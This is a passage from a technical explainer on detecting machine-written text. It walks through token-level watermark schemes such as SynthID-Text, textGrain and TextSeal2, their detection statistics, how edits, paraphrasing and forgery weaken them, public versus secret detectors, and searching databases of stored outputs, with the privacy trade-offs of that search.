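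Neither remedy addresses the case of many texts written with the same key. If a thousand people send the same prompt, Aaronson's scheme gives them all the same answer, because the key and the prompt determine every token. Clicking "regenerate" also returns the same text. SynthID-Text is more random because its candidates vary, but each extra round concentrates the probability further on one word.

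textGrain's budget addresses this directly. With $\beta = 0.5$, the key uses at most half of each token's entropy, and fresh randomness supplies the rest, so answers to the same prompt can differ. The signal is weaker as a result. Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free scheme can yield more evidence per token than the entropy its key removes. For the weather word, with 1.30 bits of entropy, a budget of one half caps the evidence at 0.65 bits. Every scheme faces this limit, so the useful comparison is how much text each one detects when the answers are equally varied.

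Sander and colleagues made that comparison on 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. SynthID-Text and textGrain each had a detection rate of 89%, TextSeal2 had 91%, and TextSeal, Meta's earlier scheme, had 81%. TextSeal varies its output by choosing randomly between two keys, and its detector has to average over both because it doesn't know which key produced a given token. The Meta team was testing its own product against its own version of textGrain, whose code is not public, so small differences mean little. OpenAI's extra machinery in textGrain gave no clear advantage over SynthID-Text on this test.

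Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee argue that textGrain also has a weakness in predictable text. Let $\Delta$ be the total probability of every token except the most likely one. When $\Delta$ is small, the number of tokens needed grows roughly with $1/\Delta$ for Aaronson's scheme, but with $1/\Delta^2$ for textGrain with a fixed number of columns. If $\Delta$ falls by a factor of ten, Aaronson's scheme needs about ten times as much text and textGrain about a hundred times as much. The result applies to very long texts and doesn't give the exact number of tokens needed in a given case. They attribute the loss to the limited number of columns rather than the entropy budget, because they could construct another scheme that preserves just as much randomness and avoids the loss. More columns would help, but the software would have to fill and solve a larger table for every token.

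### Watermarks that nobody can notice without the key

Cryptographers have a stricter standard. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir call a watermark undetectable if no practical test can tell the watermarked model from the original without the key, even a test that sends the model as many prompts as it likes and chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers. In symbols, for every efficient algorithm $D$,

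$$\left|\Pr[D^{\text{original}} = 1] - \Pr[D^{\text{watermarked}} = 1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

where $D$ outputs 1 or 0 after questioning the model, $\lambda$ sets the level of security, and $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/\lambda$. This implies that quality can't suffer in any way that a user could measure, since a measurable drop would itself be a test.

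Aaronson's scheme with a short window fails this standard, because a user can detect the watermark by sending the same prompt twice and getting the same long answer.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir avoid the problem by starting the watermark only after an opening stretch of ordinary random draws. Their software tracks how improbable this opening is by summing $-\log_2 p$ over its tokens, a quantity they call empirical entropy. Once the sum is large enough, the opening is almost certainly unique, and the software uses it together with the key to generate the numbers for what follows. Two answers to the same prompt then begin differently, and so receive unrelated numbers.

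At the weather word's 1.30 bits per token, a text would need about 100 tokens to build up 128 bits, a common security level in cryptography. Predictable text would need many more. The opening stretch also has to reach the detector intact, because changing one word in it changes every number computed from it. Schemes with short windows recover from an edit within a few tokens, which is probably why providers have preferred them.

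### Does the text get worse?

In the largest test of quality, Dathathri and colleagues at Google sent a random share of live Gemini queries to a model with a distortion-free SynthID-Text watermark. Across nearly 20 million responses, they compared how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on its answers and on those of the ordinary model. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate study, human raters who compared watermarked and ordinary answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

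This is good evidence that readers don't mind the watermark in everyday use. It's weaker evidence about specialised tasks, because most users never click either button and a small loss in a task like legal drafting would be undetectable among millions of ordinary questions. Ratings of single answers also can't show whether answers have become less varied.

Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, though it gives no figures. It expects the watermark in code to appear mostly where the wording is free, such as in comments, and to have a negligible effect on the code itself. OpenAI said textGrain "matched or exceeded the performance of other approaches we tested", including SynthID-Text, but Rijo points out that OpenAI's documents contain no figures for the comparison.

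Sander and colleagues checked for distortion more directly. If software draws tokens from the model's distribution, the average surprise of those tokens, $-\ln p$, should equal the distribution's average entropy. For TextSeal2, SynthID-Text and their version of textGrain, they found no difference from ordinary sampling. The test was sensitive enough to detect a deliberately flawed variant that was off by about 0.012 per token. TextSeal2 also left accuracy on competition mathematics problems unchanged. These results come from open models of moderate size, but the mathematics behind them doesn't depend on the model.

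### What the developer has to decide

A longer context window makes the watermark easier to damage by editing. With a window of $k$ tokens, replacing one token in the finished text spoils the scores at that position and the next $k$ positions. Each isolated change therefore spoils four scores with a window of three, which Sander and colleagues use, and two with a window of one. But shorter windows recur more often, which causes more repetition or leaves more tokens unmarked. They also make the watermark easier to learn. If the green list depends only on the preceding token, someone who collects enough output can work out which words follow "and" suspiciously often, and then forge or remove the watermark.

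*LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that avoid token windows by generating whole candidate sentences and keeping one whose meaning falls in a region determined by the key. These watermarks survive rewording better, but the provider has to generate extra sentences that are discarded and run a second model to represent the sentences' meaning.

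Strength is the next choice. It is $\delta$ and $\gamma$ in a green list, the number of rounds in SynthID-Text and $\beta$ in textGrain. Aaronson's original rule has no such setting, since the key always determines the whole choice. TextSeal2 adds one by blending the keyed numbers with fresh noise. It first converts each keyed number into a value $z_v$ from a standard bell curve, then computes

$$\tilde z_v = \rho\, z_v + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\;\eta_v,$$

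where $\eta_v$ is new noise from the same bell curve. The result again follows a standard bell curve, so the software can convert it back to a number between 0 and 1 and run the race as before. At $\rho = 0$ there is no watermark, and at $\rho = 1$ the key settles everything. A value of 0.81 removes about half of each token's entropy. This gives much the same control as textGrain's $\beta$ without solving a transport problem at each step, which took 1–3 milliseconds per token in the Meta team's main implementation and 0.2–0.4 in a minimal one.

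To handle repeated phrases, the developer has to decide how long the software should store each window. Storing it for one answer takes little memory and prevents loops. Storing it across all answers would restore some variety between them, but the list would keep growing and common phrases would soon carry no watermark.

A provider might use separate keys for different customers, or replace a key from time to time in case it leaks. Phan and colleagues warn that the detector must then try every key that could have been in use, and each attempt adds another chance of a false match. With ten independent keys and a false positive rate of 1% for each, almost 10% of human texts would match at least one.

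A less obvious decision concerns speed. Many providers use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. When the large model rejects a draft, it has to supply a replacement from an adjusted distribution. The software can't simply reuse the same keyed numbers for this, because the draft has already won a race with them and the remaining numbers are no longer typical. Drawing the replacement with a second key avoids the distortion but splits the signal. Sander and colleagues measured the loss on 200-token answers, again at equal variety and 0.1% false positives:

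| Scheme | Detection rate, ordinary decoding | Detection rate, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

TextSeal2 avoids most of the loss by running another race on the leftover probabilities to choose replacements. OpenAI's own method for textGrain instead checks drafts against the watermarked distributions. It reached 84%, but the large model accepted fewer drafts, so each round produced 5% fewer tokens. A detection rate measured with ordinary decoding may therefore be too high for a service that uses speculative decoding.

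### Models that anyone can download

All four schemes run in the sampling software, so anyone who runs an open model can leave the watermark out. Hiding the key in the published code wouldn't help, because a user could find the key or delete the lines that use it. Christ, Gunn and colleagues point out in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* that the usual methods depend on keeping the model's parameters secret.

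Another method puts the watermark in the model's weights, its learned parameters. Before release, the developer adds a small random number to the score of every token in the model's final layer. This makes some tokens slightly more likely than others in every context, whatever software runs the model. The random numbers serve as the key, and someone who knows them can look for the resulting pattern in the text. The method works like a green list that never changes, so it also shifts the model's distribution.

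Christ and colleagues prove that the watermark is hard to remove under certain assumptions about what the attacker knows. These assumptions matter because an attacker with the original weights can subtract them from the watermarked weights to recover the key. In experiments on two older open models, adding enough noise to the weights to cut the detection rate to 50% also reduced the text's quality score to 0 out of 100.

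Other methods train the model to produce a watermark by itself. Phan and colleagues note that further training, merging with another model or training a new model on the outputs can weaken these watermarks. People routinely adapt open models by training them further or merging them, so a watermark may fade without anyone trying to remove it. Detecting the watermark may also require many outputs from the same model, which someone checking a single essay doesn't have.

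## Checking a text for a watermark

To look for a watermark, the detector repeats the hashing step from generation on the finished text. It needs the key and the provider's tokenizer but not the prompt. The procedure is much the same for every scheme:

1. Split the text into tokens.
2. For each token, put the key and the preceding window through the hash function to recompute the keyed number that belongs to that token in that place.
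3. Convert the number into a score that tends to be higher in watermarked text.
4. Add up the scores, counting each combination of window and token only once.
5. Compare the total with the totals that chance produces in unmarked text.

In the last step, the checker can calculate the false positive rate instead of estimating it from thousands of human texts, which gives watermarks an advantage over the other three methods. This is possible because people who don't know the key can't favor words with high numbers, so in human text the numbers behave like random draws. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani, 2026) contrasts this calculated rate with the error rates of trained classifiers, which shift from one subject to another.

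### From keyed numbers to a total

With green lists, a token scores 1 if it is green and 0 if it is red. In human text each token has a chance $\gamma$ of being green, so $n$ tokens contain $\gamma n$ green ones on average. The z-score measures how many standard deviations the actual count $G$ lies above that average:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$ and 130 of 200 tokens are green. The expected count by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so $z = 30/7.07 \approx 4.24$. About one human text in 75,000 would have at least 130 green tokens. Detectors often require a z-score above 4, according to Mansouri and colleagues. For a 1% false positive rate, 117 green tokens would be enough.

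Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, score SynthID-Text in a similar way. Each token gets a score of 0 or 1 in every round of the tournament, and the detector adds up the scores. With 30 rounds, 200 tokens yield 6,000 scores. The total for human text averages 3,000, with a standard deviation of about 39.

In Aaronson's scheme, each token in the text scores $-\ln(1-r)$, where $r$ is its keyed number. In the earlier example, "overcast" had a keyed number of 0.9, so it scores 2.30, while "grey", at 0.5, would have scored 0.69. Human text averages 1 per token. Its total over $n$ tokens follows a Gamma distribution with mean $n$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}$, so only 1% of 200-token human texts total more than about 234.

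The average score per word in watermarked text depends on how much choice the model had. If $k$ words are equally likely, the chosen one scores $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{k}$ on average. This is 1 when only one word is possible, 1.5 for two words and 2.93 for ten. The weather word, with its unequal probabilities, averages 1.69, so 200 such words would total about 337.

OpenAI's textGrain, as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee describe it, uses the same sum. The detector recomputes the blocks, the table and the selected column, then looks up the keyed number for the block that contains the token. It converts that number to a value $r$ between 0 and 1, based on its rank among all possible values, and applies $-\ln(1-r)$ as before.

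### Why repeated phrases count once

These calculations assume that the scores are independent, and repetition breaks that assumption. If a person happens to write a high-scoring phrase, it gets the same high scores every time they repeat it.

Suppose a person writes a 200-token song that consists of the same 50 tokens four times. Under the $-\ln(1-r)$ score, the total still averages 200, but its standard deviation is 28 instead of 14, which raises the chance of wrongly passing the 1% threshold to about 12%. Sander and colleagues therefore score each pair of window and token only once. The song then counts as 50 tokens, and the detector uses the threshold for that length.

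### Length and predictability

Doubling the length of a text doubles the expected excess over chance but multiplies the standard deviation by only 1.41, so the z-score grows with the square root of the length. If 65% of tokens are green, the z-score is 2.1 for 50 tokens, 3.0 for 100, 4.2 for 200 and 6.0 for 400.

Rijo reports that in OpenAI's own tests of textGrain, at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). If every passage carried the same signal per token, doubling the length should have raised the detection rate from 80% to about 98%. The rate probably fell short because the model has little choice of tokens in some passages, however long they are.

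OpenAI says detection rates are "substantially lower" for content with less freedom in word choice, such as mathematics. In Aaronson's scheme, for example, when the model gives "Mathematica" a probability of 0.999, the watermark raises the average score from 1 to only about 1.007. With the sum test, reaching an average z-score of 4 takes about 35 weather words, but more than 300,000 tokens as predictable as "Mathematica".

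Code is hard for the same reason. Once a programmer has named a variable, the model has to use that name. Code is also repetitive, which leaves fewer distinct tokens to score. In mathematics, each line of a derivation largely fixes the next.

The detector can recover part of the loss by giving predictable tokens less weight. In one version that Sander and colleagues describe, a second language model estimates the entropy at each position, and the detector weights the scores accordingly. Suppose half of a 200-token text is weather words and the other half is words forced by the context. The forced words add chance variation but no signal. The average z-score is 4.8 if the detector counts all the words equally and 6.9 if it ignores the forced ones. The drawback is that the checker also has to run a language model.

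### Why small edits do so much damage

Suppose each token's score depends on that token and the four before it. The score stays intact only if all five tokens do. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, each score has a $0.75^5$, or about 24%, chance of staying intact. The other scores become random, as in text without a watermark.

The table shows what such an edit does to a text that started with a z-score of 4.24:

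| Tokens each score depends on | Scores left intact | Average z-score after the edit | Text needed to get back to 4.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 3.2 | 1.8 times as much |
| 2 | 56% | 2.4 | 3.2 times |
| 3 | 42% | 1.8 | 5.6 times |
| 4 | 32% | 1.3 | 10 times |
| 5 | 24% | 1.0 | 18 times |

*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2024) proposes the design in the first row, a green list that never changes, and proves that it is twice as robust to edits as a list that depends on the preceding token. Replacing every other token with a synonym spoils every score that depends on two neighboring tokens, while a fixed list keeps half its evidence. However, a fixed list is the easiest kind to work out from samples of the model's output.

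Rijo reports a similarly sharp drop in OpenAI's tests, where textGrain's detection rate fell to 17% after 25% of the words were changed. If the rate was between 80% and 95% before the changes, a bell-curve estimate implies that 35–43% of the signal survived, close to the table's values for scores that depend on three or four tokens.

Failing to find the watermark in such a text is very weak evidence against machine writing. With a detection rate of 17% and a false positive rate of 1%, a negative result multiplies the odds of machine writing by 0.84, compared with 0.05 for an untouched 400-token psychology passage. A positive result in the edited text is still fairly strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds by 17.

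Edits scattered at random are close to the worst case for detecting a watermark. If someone instead rewrites one block of 50 tokens in a 200-token text, a quarter of the text changes, but 73% of the token scores stay intact even when each score depends on five tokens.

Adding human text also weakens the signal. If a student pastes the 200 tokens with 130 green ones into an essay of 1,000 tokens, the 30 extra green tokens remain, but the standard deviation rises to 15.8 and the z-score drops from 4.24 to 1.9. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark may be undetectable in text that is too short, heavily rewritten or mixed with other copy.

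A detector can search for the part of the text where the evidence of a watermark is concentrated. Mansouri and colleagues slide a window along the sequence of green and red tokens and compute a z-score for each stretch. They also paraphrase the text several more times to see how stable each stretch's z-score is. A classifier then combines these measurements. It reached an AUROC of 0.912 on 1,500-token texts that a model had already paraphrased eight times.

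The classifier beat a single z-score by more than ten percentage points, but its AUROC of 0.912 is compatible with a poor detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. It also lacks the main advantage of a watermark test, a false positive rate that follows from a formula, so its users must calibrate it on human-written texts.

### The detection boundary for textGrain

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved in October 2026 how much editing textGrain can withstand before no test can detect it. Let $n$ be the length of the text, $\varepsilon$ the share of tokens whose link to the key survives the editing, and $\Delta$, as before, the total probability of every token except the most likely one. They let $\varepsilon$ and $\Delta$ shrink as the text gets longer, with $\varepsilon$ proportional to $n^{-p}$ and $\Delta$ to $n^{-q}$.

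With a fixed number of columns and a constant entropy budget, a detector's errors vanish in the long run if $p + q < \frac{1}{2}$, but no test does better than guessing if $p + q > \frac{1}{2}$. The boundary for Aaronson's scheme is $2p + q = 1$, so its watermark can be detected over a wider range of $p$ and $q$.

Editing multiplies the earlier length requirements, $1/\Delta^2$ for textGrain and $1/\Delta$ for Aaronson's scheme, by $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the share of tokens that survive therefore quadruples the required length for both, so textGrain is no more sensitive to editing than Aaronson's scheme is.

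When $p = q = \frac{1}{4}$, a tenth of the tokens in a 10,000-token text keep their link to the key, and the alternatives to the most likely token have a total probability of a tenth. These values lie exactly on textGrain's boundary and well inside the detectable region for Aaronson's scheme. But the theorem describes how the requirements grow, so it doesn't establish whether a particular text of that length is detectable.

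The theorem also shows that when textGrain has a fixed number of columns, OpenAI's test, which sums $-\ln(1-r)$, works wherever any test could. With a constant entropy budget, letting the number of columns grow with the length of the text makes more text detectable, and with enough columns textGrain matches Aaronson's scheme. But the sum test misses these additional cases. Even where the sum test works, its rate of missed watermarks falls more slowly with text length than the best possible rate.

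Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee instead propose a "weighted multiscale binomial" test, which counts the tokens that score above each of several cutoffs rather than adding up all the scores. This helps because predictable text contains a few very high scores among many that are due to chance, and a sum obscures the high ones. The same weakness explains part of the 300,000-token figure for "Mathematica", since the sum isn't the best test for Aaronson's scheme either.

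The new test uses the same token scores as OpenAI's test and can be run without knowing the model's probabilities, the entropy budget or the amount of editing. A provider could therefore adopt it without changing the watermark, and use it on text already in circulation. The proofs that the test is optimal apply to very long texts, so they don't show how much it would improve detection at 200 or 400 tokens.

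### Can a watermark be impossible to remove?

Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without making the text significantly worse. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to practically any other.

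In the proof, an attacker keeps making such changes and rejects any that lower the quality. After enough steps, the text is close to a random good answer and almost unrelated to the one the model wrote. A detector with a low false positive rate flags few random good answers, so it will usually miss this one too. The argument doesn't depend on the key or the details of the scheme, and it holds even if the detector is secret.

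The assumptions are plausible for essays and emails, where people can recognise a good answer and there are many ways to write one. They are less plausible for long technical work that the attacker can't judge or that one small change would ruin. Christ and colleagues' proof for open models assumes that the attacker has limited knowledge of high-quality text, because otherwise the attacker could ignore the watermarked model and train a new one.

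The theorem doesn't rule out watermarks that survive limited editing, or that catch people who don't try to hide their use of a language model. It also doesn't make a positive result less reliable, because it concerns missed watermarks, not false alarms.

In practice, a much simpler attack than the one in the proof can often remove a watermark. Without access to a detector, Milis and colleagues used a small open model to reword watermarked answers that averaged about 360 tokens. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector failed to flag 70–95% of the reworded answers, depending on the watermark.

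### Forgery

A forger wants the detector to find a watermark in text that the provider's model didn't write, or didn't write in that form. Milis and colleagues mention that a forger might do this to blame a provider for a defamatory sentence or to fabricate evidence of compliance with the law.

Some forgers edit genuine watermarked text. A watermark that survives light editing also survives an edit that reverses the meaning of a sentence, so resistance to removal makes this kind of forgery easier. Other forgers learn the watermark's pattern from a large collection of watermarked text. In tests by Milis and colleagues, this approach succeeded on most texts when the context window was two tokens long, but on at most 3% when it was three.

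The calculated false positive rate accounts only for chance matches. A z-score of 4.24 makes such a match very unlikely, but someone could still have put the pattern there on purpose or changed a crucial word afterwards. This matters most when the text itself is the offence, as with a threat or a libel, and someone other than the accused could have altered it.

### A secret or a public detector

Most people still can't test a text for Claude's watermark, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Providers restrict their detectors partly because an attacker could use a public one to find out which changes to a text evade detection. But this means anyone with a text of unknown origin depends on each company for access to its detector.

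Milis and colleagues measured how much a public detector would help an attacker. They tested Aaronson's scheme and green lists, each with one key and with two, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table gives the range of success rates across the four watermarks when the attacker used a model to reword the text:

| What the detector reveals | Successful removal | Successful forgery |
|---|---|---|
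| Nothing, because it is secret | 70–95% | 0–0.4% |
| Yes or no | 81–99% | 0.3–1.1% |
| A score for every token | 99.5–100% | 6–79% |

Keeping the detector secret does little to prevent watermark removal, which usually succeeds anyway. The main danger is forgery, which depends on how much the detector reveals. Forgery succeeds at a rate close to chance when the detector answers only yes or no, but becomes practical when it gives token scores. Publishing an exact p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score as high, is nearly as risky because an attacker can compare the values before and after a change. A yes-or-no service also lets someone removing a watermark stop as soon as the verdict changes, though the provider can limit the number of queries.

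The ideal watermark would be a cryptographic signature that anyone can verify and nobody can forge. Milis and colleagues judge that no existing version is robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. Some work only if an unbroken stretch of the text survives, and others are impractical for predictable text.

They propose a compromise in which the watermark has two keys, one published and one kept private by the provider. In untouched text, the scores under the two keys are similar on average. A forger who can see only the public key raises the public score more than the private one, and the provider can test for that gap. The provider's software takes the difference between the two scores at each token, flips the signs of these differences at random many times, and counts how often the total is as lopsided as the real one. TextSeal2 can extend the idea to one key for each organisation that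 runs checks, as Sander and colleagues note, although each key's test gets weaker as the number of keys grows.

The compromise limits forgery but doesn't prevent it. When attackers knew about the second test and adjusted for it, up to 45% of their forgeries passed both of the provider's checks. Members of the public have only the public key, so they can't look for the gap, and the same kind of forgery passed the public test more than 99% of the time.

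## Searching a database of stored outputs

Paraphrasing often removes a watermark because it replaces the words that carried the pattern. Most of the content survives, so a provider that has stored its model's outputs can search them for similar content instead. Krishna and colleagues proposed this method in 2023. The provider's software converts each stored output into an index entry that can be searched quickly. It then converts a suspect text in the same way, finds the most similar entry and checks whether the similarity is above the threshold.

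In the version that Puccetti describes, a text with no similar entry counts as human-written. Xiang and colleagues label such a text "unknown", which is more accurate because another company's model may have written it or the provider may have deleted its copy.

### Word overlap and meaning vectors

Krishna and colleagues tried two kinds of index. The first uses BM25, a standard search-engine formula that ranks stored texts by the words they share with the query:

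$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{w \in q} \mathrm{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f_w\,(k+1)}{f_w + k\,(1 - b + b\,|d|/L)}$$

Here $f_w$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the stored text $d$, $|d|$ is the length of that text, and $L$ is the average length of the stored texts. The settings $k$ and $b$ are often 1.2 and 0.75. $\mathrm{IDF}(w)$ is a weight that is higher for rarer words. In a common version, with 15 million stored texts, a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.69, and a word found in only 150 has a weight of 11.5. A shared surname can therefore count about 17 times as much as a shared "was". The fraction limits the effect of repetition. With $k = 1.2$ and a text of average length, a word's weight is multiplied by 1 if the word occurs once, by 1.375 if it occurs twice, and never by more than 2.2.

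BM25 scores grow with the length of the query, so a single threshold wouldn't suit all texts. Krishna and colleagues used BM25 only to find the best match. They then scored its similarity to the query from 0 to 1 by dividing twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in both texts. If a 100-word essay and a 120-word stored answer share 80 words, the score is 160/220, or 0.73.

The second kind of index uses meaning vectors, also known as embeddings. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the suspect text's vector $\mathbf{y}'$ and the closest of the stored vectors $\mathbf{y}_i$:

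$$\text{score} = \max_i \frac{\mathbf{y}' \cdot \mathbf{y}_i}{|\mathbf{y}'|\,|\mathbf{y}_i|}$$

An exact copy has a similarity score of 1. With P-SP, the network that Krishna and colleagues used, different human translations of the same paragraph averaged 0.76, while random pairs of paragraphs from the same book scored 0.09.

"The weather today was cold and grey" and "It was a chilly, overcast day" share only the word "was", so BM25 gives them almost no similarity, but good meaning vectors for the two sentences should be close together. BM25 can do better on longer texts, because a paraphrase usually keeps many names and technical terms.

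### The 2023 experiment

To test the search on reworded text, Krishna and colleagues built a paraphrasing model, DIPPER, with settings for how many words to change and how much to reorder the content. They collected about 3,000 answers to questions from each of three language models. At the strongest settings, DIPPER changed roughly 60% of the words. They chose thresholds that 1% of human answers to the same questions would exceed. For GPT-2 XL, the smallest of the three models, the search found this share of the heavily paraphrased answers:

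| Database | BM25 | Meaning vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 answers from GPT-2 XL | 97.8% | 87.7% |
| 9,000 answers from all three models | 95.2% | 75.4% |
| 3,000 answers from GPT-2 XL and 43,000 other chatbot responses | 97.5% | 84.8% |

BM25 was also better for the other two models, and it did much better than the other detectors tested on the same paraphrases. Both kinds of index found every answer that DIPPER hadn't changed.

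Adding 6,000 answers to the same questions harmed detection more than adding 43,000 responses on other subjects. This is probably because each human answer could then resemble any of three machine answers to the same question, so the threshold had to rise.

A larger test used two databases of 15 million outputs each, all generated by versions of T5-XXL, an older Google model. One database held imitations of books from Project Gutenberg, and the other held imitations of Wikipedia articles. Outputs shorter than 50 tokens were discarded, and the test searched for paraphrases of 2,000 of the rest. At a 1% false positive rate, BM25 found 97.3% of the book paraphrases and 80.4% of the Wikipedia ones. With only a million outputs in each database, it found 98.3% and 90.0%.

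The length of the text mattered more. With a database of 2 million outputs, the search detected less than a quarter of the paraphrases when it had only their first 20 words. The detection rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 words.

Sadasivan and colleagues then ran texts through DIPPER repeatedly. The search worked well after one round, but taking the best of five rounds reduced its accuracy to nearly 50%. The text remained fluent, but *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that it is unclear whether the rewriting changed the content too much or the search missed texts that were still equivalent.

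Later research has added little to these figures. Puccetti's 2026 table of established techniques lists only the 2023 paper under logging, the general term for keeping a record of outputs. *FAID* (2025) also searches a database of vectors, but to classify a text as human, machine or mixed rather than to find it among one provider's outputs.

### Searching billions of outputs

A human text causes a false positive if even one stored output happens to resemble it closely enough. Suppose that each of $N$ entries has the same small chance $p$ of matching, independently of the others. The false positive rate is then

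$$f = 1 - (1-p)^N \approx Np.$$

For a 1% false positive rate with a billion entries, the probability $p$ that an unrelated text matches a given entry can be at most about one in 100 billion. A threshold that gives 1% false positives with 15 million entries would give about 49% with a billion.

Instead of estimating $p$, the provider can compare human texts against the whole database and set the threshold from their scores. It has to repeat this as the database grows, and each increase in the threshold makes the search miss more paraphrases.

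The first row of the table gives measured detection rates. The other rows are extrapolations that assume a service stores a billion outputs a day and the detection rate keeps falling by the same number of percentage points for every tenfold increase in database size.

| Entries searched | Chance match allowed per entry | Book paraphrases found | Wikipedia paraphrases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 1 in 1.5 billion | 97% | 80% |
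| 1 billion (one day) | 1 in 100 billion | 96% | 66% |
| 14 billion (two weeks) | 1 in 1.4 trillion | 95% | 56% |
| 365 billion (one year) | 1 in 36.5 trillion | 94% | 45% |

These forecasts are rough because they extend a trend seen over a 15-fold range to a range of more than 20,000-fold. Krishna and colleagues are optimistic because they expect long texts to differ in so many details that close matches by chance remain rare, and because they regard BM25 as a basic method that providers could improve on. They also suggest letting a teacher search only the weeks in which students worked on an assignment. The last two rows differ in whether the search is restricted this way.

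Real entries, however, are not independent. A thousand people who ask the same question get similar answers, and a human text that doesn't resemble one of them probably won't resemble the rest, so the database contains fewer independent chances of a false match than its size suggests. But people also write about the subjects they ask chatbots about, so the database contains many similar entries on the topic of a typical student essay. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between each document in a large collection and its nearest neighbor, which is the score that a vector search uses. As the collection grew, the rate of near-duplicates at first followed a predictable trend and then increased much faster. If stored outputs behave in the same way, the table underestimates the risk of false matches when the search uses meaning vectors.

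Unaltered copies are much easier to detect. Two people almost never write the same 50 words in a row by chance, so a search for long identical passages can work in a database of almost any size.

Storage isn't the main obstacle. A vector representing an output's meaning typically has 768 numbers. At two bytes per number, the vectors for a billion outputs a day would take about 1.5 terabytes a day, or roughly 560 terabytes a year. The text would take about 2.5 terabytes a day at 500 tokens per output, using the five bytes per token that Krishna and colleagues assumed. In 2023, they estimated ChatGPT's output at 5 terabytes a month.

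One vector per output may not be enough. If a student copies one paragraph from a long answer, the paragraph's vector may differ considerably from the whole answer's. Splitting each answer into five passages, each with its own vector, would help, but it would multiply the storage and the number of possible chance matches by five.

Searching 15 million outputs took Krishna and colleagues one second on a 14-core processor, so a billion would take about 67 seconds and a year's outputs nearly seven hours. A provider can divide the search among many machines. It can also use software such as FAISS, which speeds up vector searches by checking only the most promising groups of entries, at the risk of missing the closest one.

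### When the model didn't compose the matching text

A database of millions of explanations of photosynthesis will include most sensible ways to explain it in three sentences, so a student who writes one without help may match a stored output. Krishna and colleagues accept that the method may not work for short answers or for tasks with few possible outputs, such as translating a single sentence. Even for longer work, a threshold set using human essays on assorted subjects may be too low for 200 answers to the same exam question, so the provider should calibrate it on human answers to similar questions.

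Quotations cause another kind of false match. If someone asks a model for the Gettysburg Address, Lincoln's words enter the database as model output. Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the model's training data and treating a text found in both places as a likely quotation. This requires a second, very large index. A student who copied a machine-written web page would also go undetected if that page was in the training data.

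Text that users paste in is harder to deal with, because the database also stores essays that a model has only proofread. A malicious person could plant another writer's work there by asking the model to repeat it, and the search would then flag the original. Sadasivan and colleagues found it easy to make the detector flag human text, and reported that such attacks could reduce its performance to 0%.

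The provider could compare each output with the prompt and leave whatever the user supplied out of the database. But Krishna and colleagues recommend storing prompts together with outputs, to catch people who have a model write an essay in short pieces and paste the earlier pieces back each time. Storing prompts would put user-supplied text back in the database, including every essay pasted in for correction.

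The date of a stored output can help an accused writer, because an essay that existed before the matching output can't have been copied from it. A service that protects users' privacy by answering only yes or no would conceal that date.

### Keeping private conversations

If a model wrote an essay in September, the provider can find it in December only if it has kept the model's September outputs. These include other people's letters about illnesses, debts and divorces. Xiang and colleagues write that storing outputs for longer lets providers find more texts but increases the legal risk and the harm from a breach. They recommend that providers report how detection rates depend on the storage period.

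Storage periods vary widely and aren't set to suit detection. Anthropic extended its period to five years for users who let it train on their chats, as Field reported in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. A student can avoid the longer period by opting out of training. Some business contracts require zero retention, where the provider keeps neither prompts nor outputs, so a search can't find text generated under them.

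Even a provider that stores outputs may have promised not to search them to detect generated text. In lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a commenter quotes an Anthropic support page stating that the company requires 30 days' storage for all use of its Mythos-class models and will not use the data for anything unrelated to safety. That restriction would probably rule out checking essays for teachers.

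The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives users in the EU the right to ask a company to delete their data. Puccetti argues that storing every output would make this right impossible to exercise. Krishna and colleagues reply that detection is important enough to override deletion requests temporarily. They cite the GDPR's exceptions for freedom of expression and legal claims, and a possible future legal duty to make text detectable. Their argument is more plausible for a few weeks' storage than for the years a university might want.

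The search service can reveal what people used the model to write. An employer could submit a draft resignation letter with a worker's name in it and see whether it matches a stored output. Krishna and colleagues propose giving access only to trusted users, returning only yes or no, limiting the number of queries, and removing private details or adding random noise. Each measure reduces the risk, but a match for a sufficiently specific text still confirms that someone generated something similar.

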